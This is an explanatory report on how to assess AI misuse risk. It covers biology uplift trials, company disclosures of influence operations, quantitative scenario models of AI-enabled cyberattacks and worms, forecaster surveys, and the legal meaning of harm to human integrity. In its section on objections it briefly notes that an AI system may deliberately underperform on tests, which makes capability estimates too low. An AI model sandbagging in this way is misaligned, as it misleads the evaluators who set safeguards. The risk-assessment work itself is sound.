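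The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. However, the participants didn't always use the models to their full potential. Around 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them scored 5.1%, and experts with only the internet scored 22.2%.

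The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that more skilled users could gain more. The study's design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models instead of being assigned at random, and a few found some of the test questions online.

On one set of problems the advantage disappeared (53.4% with models, 58.2% without). The researchers think this may be because they had given everyone the key scientific paper for the task. Much of the help models give, at least to beginners, may be in finding the right source. This explanation is tentative because an accidental omission from the participants' instructions also affected this set.

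The third study shows how much the findings depend on the definition of uplift. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if a score rises by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. The increase must meet both conditions for people who write a plan from scratch with the model and for people who use it to improve an existing plan. By this rule, they found material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

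A strict rule protects against false alarms, but a fixed threshold of ten percentage points can miss large relative increases when probabilities are small. In biology, the more pessimistic of the two expert panels estimated an average 7% chance that a model-assisted plan would lead to the delivery of a weapon. If the chance without the model had been 1%, the model would have raised it sevenfold but by only six percentage points, too little to reach the threshold on this measure. A finding of "no material uplift" therefore doesn't rule out some uplift. The experts also judged the plans only on paper, since carrying them out would be unethical.

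*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This fits the results, although the studies also differed in their participants, models and measures. None of the three studies gave models to trained biologists, who may be better at spotting a wrong answer and asking the right follow-up question. Hong and Zhang's teams used models from 2025, and newer models are now more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

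Results like these are hard to predict. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. An assessor with only that benchmark might have expected great uplift in the laboratory.

Many experts overestimated how well novices with models would do in the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict its outcome. The median forecast for the group with models was 27%, and the virologists' median was 40%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, came closer with 16%, but that was still three times the actual result. This is a good reason to ask for wide error margins when an assessment rests on expert opinion about what novices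 could do with a model.

### Observed use: does anyone do it?

Only the last stage provides direct evidence of intent. Goldstein and Sastry suggest recording exactly what people use the system for, who they are and how often they do it. The evidence comes from companies that monitor their own services, from journalists and other outside investigators, and from incident databases.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two covert influence operations, meaning attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. In one, Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre's local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and much of what it published seemed to be their own research, not AI-generated text (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted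 Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to make fake leaked documents, but in most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating campaign material with its models. An assessor who had predicted that Russian propagandists would use chatbots to mass-produce propaganda would have identified the right actor but been largely wrong about how they would use the technology.

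The Iranian influence operation used seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles. It posted more after the US-Iran war began in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Such an increase can come entirely from a change in intent, and no test of the model would have predicted it.

Other company reports add to the picture:

- In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), accounts that generated social media posts also had ChatGPT format data for worksheets and polish work reports.
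- In August, as described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company banned accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.
- Anthropic reported in September that researchers had tried to use its models for biological work with possible harmful applications, and that it had disrupted each case, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*.

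The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, takes the Anthropic report as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. That seems right in general, but the biological cases are weaker evidence of intent than the influence operations. Anthropic says it is often hard to tell beneficial uses of biology from harmful ones, whereas someone who creates seven fake journalists clearly means to deceive.

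Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to update their bosses. People who write to their superiors have a reason to exaggerate their success, so these updates are better evidence of what the operators tried than of what they achieved.

### What detected cases reveal about undetected ones

The number of misuse cases a company detects is the true number multiplied by the share it catches, and the company usually doesn't know that share. If it bans 20 operations in a year, the true total is 40 at a detection rate of one in two, and 400 at a rate of one in twenty. If it bans 40 the next year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have caught twice the share.

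Detected cases can also differ in kind from undetected ones, and Goldstein and Sastry warn that this selection effect biases any analysis built on the detected cases. Collecting more detected cases won't remove the bias. The Russian operators wrote their internal reports in ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI a lot of material to examine. More careful or more skilled groups may be missing from the record, and they may also be more dangerous.

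Another distortion goes the other way. An AI company finds influence operations by looking at its own users, so every operation it finds uses AI. Its reports can't show what share of all influence operations use AI, or whether AI made much difference to the ones it found.

Developers also publish only some of the misuse they detect. Anthropic, as quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its published cases as examples of the "most notable and novel threat activity" it has identified. Such cases are useful for discovering new kinds of misuse, but an assessor shouldn't calculate frequencies from them, because dull and repetitive misuse may be far more common than the reports suggest.

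Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. Seemingly harmless office work on one provider's model may be part of a campaign whose harmful part runs on another's. Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, may have no provider monitoring their use, so outside investigators have to find the misuse by other means.

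One way to estimate the share of misuse that monitoring catches is for independent testers, with the company's permission, to imitate a known kind of misuse and count how often the monitors flag it. If the monitors flag 30 of 100 test cases, then 60 real detections suggest about 200 real cases. When Goldstein and Sastry wrote in 2024, no third party was verifying what companies catch.

An assessor can also estimate the total number of operations by comparing two separate lists. Suppose a company knows of 40 operations, journalists know of 20, and 10 are on both lists. The company has then found half of the journalists' operations. If it has also found half of all operations, there are about 80.

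Both estimates are likely too low. Real offenders probably try harder to hide than testers do. The company and the journalists also both tend to find the most conspicuous operations, which makes the overlap between their lists misleadingly large. Still, using the estimates as a rough minimum is more useful than treating the number of detected cases as the total.

Even a complete count would cover only past misuse. People who ignored one model may start using the next because it is better, cheaper or easier to use. So a company whose monitors have found no misuse of its current model still has to repeat the plausibility and performance tests before releasing a more capable one.

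## Putting numbers on misuse with scenario models

An assessor who has tested a system and counted detected misuse still doesn't know how much harm to expect. If a chatbot triples novices' scores on a test of hacking skills, the number of victims could stay the same or rise tenfold, depending on how many people want to attack and how often they try. The total harm also depends on how much each successful attack hurts the victim. A scenario model describes one route from misuse to harm, splits it into quantities that someone can estimate, and multiplies them to get the expected harm.

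*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes one of the most detailed methods for building such models. The team works at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. They intend the method to cover cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They don't claim that it works for more diffuse harms such as bias or lost jobs.

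### Four factors

For misuse, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

Here is the calculation for a type of online fraud, with invented figures:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
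| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | 1 |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $57.6 million | 2.88 |

In this example, AI adds $37.6 million a year in harm. The harm nearly triples, although none of the four factors doubles, because the factors multiply (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.88).

The higher chance of success contributes most. If it were the only change, expected harm would rise by $12 million, compared with $10 million for the extra attempts alone and $4 million for the extra attackers alone. These add up to $26 million. The other $11.6 million comes from the changes reinforcing each other, since a newcomer makes three attempts instead of two and each is more likely to succeed. Logarithms can divide the whole increase among the three changes because they turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 1.6 is 44% of the logarithm of 2.88,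 so the chance of success accounts for 44% of the increase, the extra attempts for 38% and the extra attackers for 17%.

By this estimate, more than half of the increase comes from a greater number of attacks. An assessor who tested only whether AI makes a single attack more likely to succeed would miss that part.

The unit used for damage per success, such as money, injuries or deaths, sets the unit for the model's estimate of harm. The SaferAI team's cyberattack models count only economic damage, although the team acknowledges that such attacks can also cause psychological harm and death. For an attack on a hospital, the models would therefore count the cost of repairs but not any injuries to patients.

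### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

The formula is simple, and most of the work goes into finding defensible values for it. Murray and colleagues do this in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of victim and a type of attack. Their lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few realistic ones, mostly with precedents, in which AI might make a difference.
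2. Split each scenario into parameters. These are the four factors above, with a separate chance of success for each stage of the attack.
3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the value of each parameter when attackers have no useful AI. The evidence comes from crime statistics, past cases and expert reviewers.
4. Pick indicators of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Map the indicators to uplift. Experts estimate what each parameter would be if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
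6. Combine all the estimates by computer simulation.

Splitting an attack into smaller stages makes each one easier to estimate and shows which stages hold attackers back, but it can also lose information. An expert estimating whether a gang will get into a company's network can draw on how often gangs succeed by any route. If the assessor splits the question into phishing, stolen passwords and software flaws, the model leaves out gangs that get in by bribing an employee.

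The assessor also has to specify how the parts of the model combine. Suppose a phishing e-mail works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 20% of the time, independently of each other. If the attack needs both, its chance of success is 6%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, the chance is 30% + 20% − 6% = 44%. If the attacker can try only one and picks at random, it is 25%.

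The team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, to check that reviewers of the baseline were paying attention. The expert objected to all three. The result is reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer, and honest mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones.

For the fourth step, the team prefer benchmarks because they take less work than uplift studies or red-teaming and can be used on many AI systems. Uplift studies and red-teaming give fuller evidence, but only about the system tested. A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble what the parameter describes, and even the best AI systems still score well below its maximum.

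For the fifth step, experts look at a benchmark task and imagine an AI system for which this is the hardest task it can reliably solve. They then estimate a parameter, such as the chance that a criminal group with this system could write a certain kind of malware. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that links benchmark performance to the parameter. When a new AI system comes out, an assessor can use its benchmark score to find the estimate on the curve without going back to the experts.

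### Expert ranges and simulation

Structured expert elicitation turns experts' judgement into numbers while limiting overconfidence and group pressure. Murray and colleagues use a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every parameter: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their numbers, which the team combine.

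They do this by Monte Carlo simulation, which means calculating the result many times with randomly drawn inputs. In the fraud example, the first draw might be 1,100 attackers, 4 attempts, a 6% chance of success and $150,000 in damage, which gives $39.6 million. The next draw might give $90 million. Values that the experts consider more likely are drawn more often. After thousands of draws, the assessor can calculate what share of the results exceeds, say, $100 million.

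Each draw takes all its values from a single expert. An expert who is pessimistic about one parameter may be pessimistic about the others too, and mixing the experts' answers within a draw would hide this.

Simulation also avoids the mistake of simply multiplying best guesses. Experts tend to give the most likely value, which can be far below the average when the range is lopsided. Suppose an expert thinks that a successful fraud most likely costs $200,000, but that the cost could be as low as $50,000 or as high as $2 million. For quantities like this, the team use a distribution whose average is

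(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Here that comes to $475,000 per fraud. In the example with AI, 1,200 attackers each make three attempts with an 8% chance of success, which produces 288 successful frauds a year. The expected harm is therefore $136.8 million a year rather than $57.6 million, even though the best guess of the harm per fraud hasn't changed.

The resulting range reflects the experts' uncertainty about average yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. A 10% chance of more than $200 million means a 10% chance that the average is that high, and the harm in a single year could be far greater. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates total risk when rare, enormous losses account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such losses separately.

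### Nine models of cyberattacks

In a second paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI team and outside specialists applied the method to nine scenarios. They based the stages of each attack on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords.

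They compared a world without useful AI with two levels of AI. The first was the best AI available in October 2025. It solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The second was a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both sets.

| Attackers | Scenario | Expected harm with the AI of October 2025 |
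|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Rises most, relative to the baseline |
| Very small group | Theft of data with bought passwords, then extortion | Rises |
| Very small group | Phishing to steal passwords and sell them | Rises |
| Crime syndicate | Overloading a company's online services | Rises |
| Crime syndicate | Ransomware against small and medium-sized firms | Rises |
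| Crime syndicate | Ransomware against large firms | Falls |
| Highly capable state-level group | Sabotage of a regional electricity supplier | Rises |
| Highly capable state-level group | Sabotage of a major electricity supplier | Rises |
| Top state cyber unit | Spying on an arms manufacturer | Falls |

Estimates of total harm were higher still for the hypothetical AI system that solves every task. The team found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more. None of the four factors dominated, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

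A language model produced most of these estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. That scenario alone has ten parameters with five benchmark tasks each, so a complete set would be 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds. To save work, the team skipped parameters with a baseline probability of at least 85%. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five fictional experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

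The team could compare the language model's estimates with those of human experts on the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities differed from the experts' by less than 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the experts estimated much larger increases in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large.

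The human estimates were an imperfect standard for comparison. Experts should usually be less certain when their estimates are far from the group's average, but only some widened their ranges much in such cases. One expert gave a value for a parameter with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty.

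The two scenarios in which AI reduces harm need particular caution. The language model's written reasons include a plausible partial explanation, that the AI tools of 2025 could mislead a skilled attacker or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which alone can lower an average.

The fraud example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the baseline range for damage is $50,000 to $2 million, with an average of $475,000, so 100 successful frauds cost $47.5 million. For the world with AI, the estimator keeps the best guess of $200,000 but narrows the range to $100,000 to $300,000, which averages $200,000. The 288 successful frauds now cost $57.6 million. Harm seems to rise by only 21% instead of nearly tripling, even though nobody claimed that AI reduces the damage from each fraud.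 With a smaller rise in the other factors, total harm would seem to fall.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but consider them useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. Where a language model supplied the estimates, however, the ranking of scenarios may also be unreliable, because the model's ranges may have narrowed more in some scenarios than in others.

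Two simplifications push the estimates up. The models leave out new defences, and they assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities. An assessor can relax the assumption about access by adding a factor for it. If safeguards kept three quarters of the attackers in the fraud example from using AI, and these attackers carried on without it, the uplift would shrink from $37.6 million to $9.4 million. Another simplification pushes the estimates down. The team mostly chose attacks with precedents, so the models miss kinds of attack that only AI makes possible.

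### Computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a 2026 GovAI study by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, examines a rare but very costly kind of attack. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. The study covers worms that damage data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017.

Halstead and Righetti split the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack, and the resulting damage. They identify the development of "elite exploits" as the main bottleneck. An exploit takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite one spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control over the machine, and works on widely used software.

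They then asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI widely enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

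A rare outcome can account for much of the expected harm. For example, if the yearly chance of a computer worm that does $10 billion in damage rose from 5% to 15% (invented figures), expected harm would rise by $1 billion a year.

The study estimates the consequences if AI provides this capability, without forecasting that it will, so it is most useful to a company deciding what to test for. GovAI concludes that AI companies have good initial reason to test for the ability to develop elite exploits, but describes the estimates as highly uncertain because the group was small and the evidence is patchy. The experts disagreed about which policies on releasing and safeguarding models would reduce the risk most.

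This approach starts closer to the harm than the SaferAI method does, because it describes what people can do in practice ("a quarter of moderately skilled attackers can develop elite exploits") rather than how an AI system performs on puzzles ("solves 55% of Cybench"). But finding out whether a quarter of moderately skilled attackers have reached this level would take a difficult study, which is much harder than looking up a benchmark score.

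### Bayesian networks

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley recommend building scenario models as Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether an employee clicks on a link. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probabilities of the second. When new evidence changes one node, the computer updates all the nodes that depend on it.

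A network for phishing could start with two nodes, one for who wrote the message and one for whether the recipient clicks. In a study that Jackson and colleagues cite, automated AI phishing achieved a click rate of 54%, about the same as human experts, while traditional phishing achieved 12%. Suppose AI writes 20% of all phishing messages (an invented figure). The overall click rate is then

0.20 × 54% + 0.80 × 12% = 20.4%

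If investigators later find that AI writes half of the messages, the estimate rises to 33%. The network can also run backwards, from an effect to its likely cause. With the original figures, AI wrote 10.8 of every 20.4 clicked messages, so a clicked message has a 53% chance of having been written by AI, although AI wrote only a fifth of all messages.

Defences can also be nodes. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If a filter this good checked every message, and worked equally well on human and AI writing, the click rate would fall from 20.4% to about 0.6% of the messages sent. This assumes that messages that get past the filter are no more convincing than the rest. They may well be more convincing, in which case the network needs an arrow from the filter node to the click node.

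Jackson and colleagues argue that these networks suit AI risk because they can combine test results, crime data and expert opinion, and because they show where an estimate came from. The networks also don't need a record of past catastrophes, since they can estimate the probability of a rare event from the conditions that would lead to it. Engineers have used them for rare accidents such as ship collisions and chains of failures in industrial plants.

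An assessor can use Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation together. The SaferAI team represents its nine scenarios as Bayesian networks and runs Monte Carlo simulations on them, with experts' ranges as inputs. The report, by contrast, presents Monte Carlo simulation as an alternative to Bayesian networks, one that usually needs historical data.

A network still can't make up for missing evidence, and it will produce a percentage whether its inputs are guesses or good data. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products. Someone has to keep reviewing both the network's structure and its numbers, because attackers may start using a route that has no node.

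### Asking forecasters directly

Assessors can also skip the scenarios and ask people how likely a harmful outcome is. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026, of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For one question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

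Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of roughly 31% by that year based on the experts' forecasts and 35% based on the superforecasters'.

The 62% includes many accidents as well as misuse, so an assessor who used it as the likelihood of misuse would overstate that likelihood. The causes forecasters mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They mentioned military systems less often, and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often still.

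The survey also compared two possible futures, one in which slow progress leaves AI a capable assistant and one in which rapid progress lets AI match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
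| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the difference in catastrophic risk as roughly fivefold. That ratio holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve. Both 2030 figures are so small that a slight change in either would alter the ratio a lot.

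The forecasts of cybercrime losses are easier to interpret because they start from a known figure. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025, about twice the 2022 total. Experts therefore expect losses to more than double by 2031 even if AI progress is slow, and to be about 52% higher than that if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, they see a one-in-four chance of losses reaching $93 billion or more. Many respondents expected AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to be a main cause.

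Direct forecasts can account for routes to harm that no modeller has thought of, but they are hard to act on. If two scenario models disagree, the assessor can check whether they differ on the number of attackers or the damage per attack. If two forecasters say 40% and 80%, they may give reasons, but the assessor can't tell from the percentages alone which assumption to investigate.

### Objections and replies

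Murray and colleagues defend exact numbers against the objection that a figure like $57.6 million suggests far more knowledge than anyone has. They argue that exact numbers let experts see precisely where they disagree. Exact predictions can also be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and nothing happens, someone has to revise it, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is compatible with almost any outcome.

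This is a good reason to use numbers while building a model, but a weaker reason to publish them to three significant digits. For one scenario, some of the human experts' estimates differed from the simulated experts' by more than a factor of ten. With that much disagreement, "tens of millions of dollars" is about as precise as an assessor can honestly be, and some assessors prefer to estimate in broad bands from the start.

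Ignoring correlation between the stages of an attack can cause larger errors than imprecise inputs. Suppose an attack has five stages and half of all attackers succeed at each one. If the stages are independent, about 3% of attacks succeed (0.5^5 ≈ 0.03). But if the same skilled half succeeds at every stage, 50% of attacks succeed. Treating the stages as independent would then produce an estimate one-sixteenth of the true value.

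The SaferAI team partly avoid this problem by asking experts how likely attackers are to succeed at a stage, given that they completed the previous one. In the example, the correct answers would be 50% for the first stage and 100% for the rest, which gives the right overall probability. This works only if experts imagine the skilled attackers who are left, rather than attackers in general.

The models still leave out other connections. Murray and colleagues point out that more people may attempt an attack when it is more likely to succeed, but their models don't link the two. They also warn about errors that affect every parameter at once. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately underperforms, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will all the estimates based on them.

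Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, mainly because a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity. The language model's estimates of probabilities closely matched the experts', which gives some support for using it instead. But the match was poor on the number of attackers and the damage per attack, which have no upper limit and can therefore change the total most. The language model's answers also varied less than the human ones, perhaps because the five fictional experts were too alike. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the estimator and the AI system whose Cybench score defined the state of the art, so it was partly estimating its own usefulness to criminals.

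More human experts would help, but they can be badly wrong too, as the forecasts for the biology laboratory trial showed.

Benchmarks stop being useful indicators once AI systems solve nearly all their tasks. The best systems' scores on Cybench rose from about 20% in early 2025 to 55–60% that autumn and about 93% by mid-2026. The team had required benchmarks that left plenty of room for higher scores, and Cybench met that condition for less than a year. When two systems score close to 100%, the curve assigns them nearly the same risk, even if one is far more capable. On Cybench, the best current systems are now closer to the hypothetical system that solves every task than to the level the team called state of the art.

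An assessor can switch to a harder benchmark, but experts then have to produce a new curve, which may take months. Murray and colleagues plan to combine several indicators into one measure of capability, so that an estimate no longer depends on a single benchmark.

A separate problem is that the benchmarks are not always relevant to the steps they are used to estimate. The team found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so they used the two hacking benchmarks for the steps that involve deception as well. Phishing by amateurs, the scenario with the largest relative increase, depends heavily on deception, but its evidence of AI ability comes from hacking tasks.

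The hardest objection to answer is that there are few outcomes to check the models against. Attackers don't publish their failures, and many victims don't report attacks. Even good crime statistics rarely separate the effect of AI from other causes. Jackson and colleagues cite industry counts in which phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but that period began more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

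Other industries also set limits on events too rare to observe directly. US aviation rules limit failures that prevent safe flight and landing to less than one in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can support such an estimate by testing individual parts thousands of times, but nobody can estimate misuse risk by running thousands of trials with real ransomware gangs.

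Scenario models can be partly checked. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving a model only the data available before a known incident and seeing whether it would have predicted the incident. This test could use a 2025 campaign in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions of uplift study results before the results are known.

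One of the models also implies that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang will carry out many more attacks that both encrypt and steal the victim's data. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't appear, the experts may have overestimated the uplift, or defenders may have improved at the same time, and we couldn't tell which from the number of attacks alone.

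## What counts as harm to human integrity

The cyberattack models measure harm only in money. That isn't enough for ALTAI, because the High-Level Expert Group on AI gives human integrity as its example of what criticality levels should relate to. The phrase is undefined, so companies can read it narrowly, as covering death and bodily injury, or broadly, as also covering lasting psychological injury, coercion and violation of the person, for example by a fake nude. The choice matters most for chatbots and image generators, which have no physical contact with people.

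### Where the phrase comes from

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity. In medicine and biology, it requires free and informed consent and bans eugenic practices, reproductive cloning and making money from the human body. The official explanations of the article cite a 2001 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice confirmed a "fundamental right to human integrity".

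This medical background makes consent central to the idea of integrity. A surgeon who operates on a patient against their will violates the patient's integrity, even if the operation makes the patient healthier. A safety engineer who looks only for injuries would miss this violation.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, developed a similar idea from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life but doesn't mention integrity. In 1985, in a case about the sexual assault of a sixteen-year-old girl with a mental disability, the court held that private life includes a person's physical and moral integrity. The court's guide to Article 8 (European Court of Human Rights, 2024) now also lists psychological integrity, and cites cases of workplace bullying and of cyberbullying by a partner.

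The court often applies a severity test, so not every unpleasant experience counts. A teacher's insults in front of the class met the test because they could humiliate the pupil and affect his psychological well-being. A magazine photo caption that wrongly identified a woman as the mayor's wife did not meet the test, although the court accepted that it might have distressed her.

An assessor can't simply copy the court's approach. In 2019 the court held that a man's serious injuries from a road accident fell outside Article 8, partly because nobody had meant to hurt him, and examined the case under the right to life instead. A car maker that adopted this rule would leave out most crash injuries. The rulings also concern what states must do to protect people. They are good evidence of which harms judges take seriously, but they don't define harm for product safety.

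The 2019 ethics guidelines connect this legal tradition to ALTAI. Under the principle of preventing harm, the experts call for the protection of human dignity and of mental and physical integrity, and they repeat the point about integrity in their passage on technical robustness. They reused much of that passage to introduce the same requirement in ALTAI but left out the sentence on integrity. Someone who reads only ALTAI's safety section therefore misses a clear sign that "human integrity" includes the mind.

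### The case for counting only bodily injury

ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), an early edition of the guide that defines hazard and harm, links safety to "the integrity of people and property". Integrity in this sense means roughly being intact, for people as for property, and harm means physical injury or damage to health or property.

The official definition has since broadened from "physical injury" in 1999 to "injury" in 2014, as IADC's *Harm*, an entry in a drilling industry lexicon, shows. The older wording still appears in Electropedia's *harm* (2013), part of an international electrical vocabulary. But even that wording includes "damage to the health of people", which can cover depression. The narrow reading therefore comes as much from engineers' habits as from their definitions. Car makers, for instance, base their severity classes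 on a medical scale of bodily injuries, as the consultancy Kugler Maag explains.

The best argument for the narrow reading is that people can check it, and criticality levels are of little use if assessors can't agree on them. ISO/IEC told standards writers to word safety requirements so that others could verify compliance, and to avoid subjective terms unless they defined them. Two doctors will usually agree on whether an X-ray shows a broken leg, but they are less likely to agree on whether a frightened user has suffered a violation of the person.

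ALTAI's structure partly supports this reading. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks about emotional attachment, addiction and manipulation under human autonomy, so a company that considers only bodily injury under safety would still meet these harms elsewhere in the list. But those questions cover whether the company took measures, not how severe the consequences could be. The company could add a safeguard against addiction without grading the harm, and then leave addiction out when deciding what to test most strictly.

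### The case for counting more

Harm to human integrity should include more than physical injury, because most software harms people through what they read, see or believe, or through decisions that others make about them. A scale that counted only physical injury would give a nudification app the lowest severity grade, however many pupils it humiliated, and a higher grade to a toaster that burned someone's finger.

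Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that supposedly objective risks reflect human choices about what to name and measure. Fractures are easier to count than humiliation, but that doesn't make them more important. The argument is a good reason to consider harms beyond bodily injury, though it doesn't determine which ones should count.

Assessors can answer much of the objection that these harms are hard to measure by asking for different evidence for each kind. For psychological injury, they can ask how long the symptoms last and whether the person can still sleep, work and keep up relationships. For coercion, the threats themselves are evidence, so no diagnosis is needed. The European Court of Human Rights has held that publishing intimate photographs to humiliate someone, tracking a victim by GPS and sending death threats are serious enough to require a criminal-law response.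 Someone who uses a family-location feature to stalk and threaten a partner could therefore violate the partner's integrity without physically injuring them.

The broad reading fits the experts' guidelines better, provided the assessor says in advance what evidence would count. Without that condition, "harm to integrity" could mean anything a user dislikes.

### Integrity, dignity, autonomy, privacy and well-being

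These notions overlap, but each covers some harms that the others largely miss:

| Notion | Example |
|---|---|
| Integrity | A surgical robot nicks a patient's liver during an operation the patient agreed to, and the cut heals without the patient ever feeling it |
| Dignity | Care-home staff get a chatbot to mock residents with dementia, who don't notice |
| Autonomy | An app tricks savers into a pension that is better than the one they would have chosen |
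| Privacy | An employee secretly reads a user's chats, and the user never finds out |
| Well-being | A streaming service's new recommendations make a viewer's evenings duller |

Integrity and well-being can conflict when medical care is imposed on someone. In a 2026 case listed in the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 8* updates, a court order forced a woman in Spain into hospital to give birth, although she wanted to do so at home. Even if the hospital was safer, the order overrode her control of her own body.

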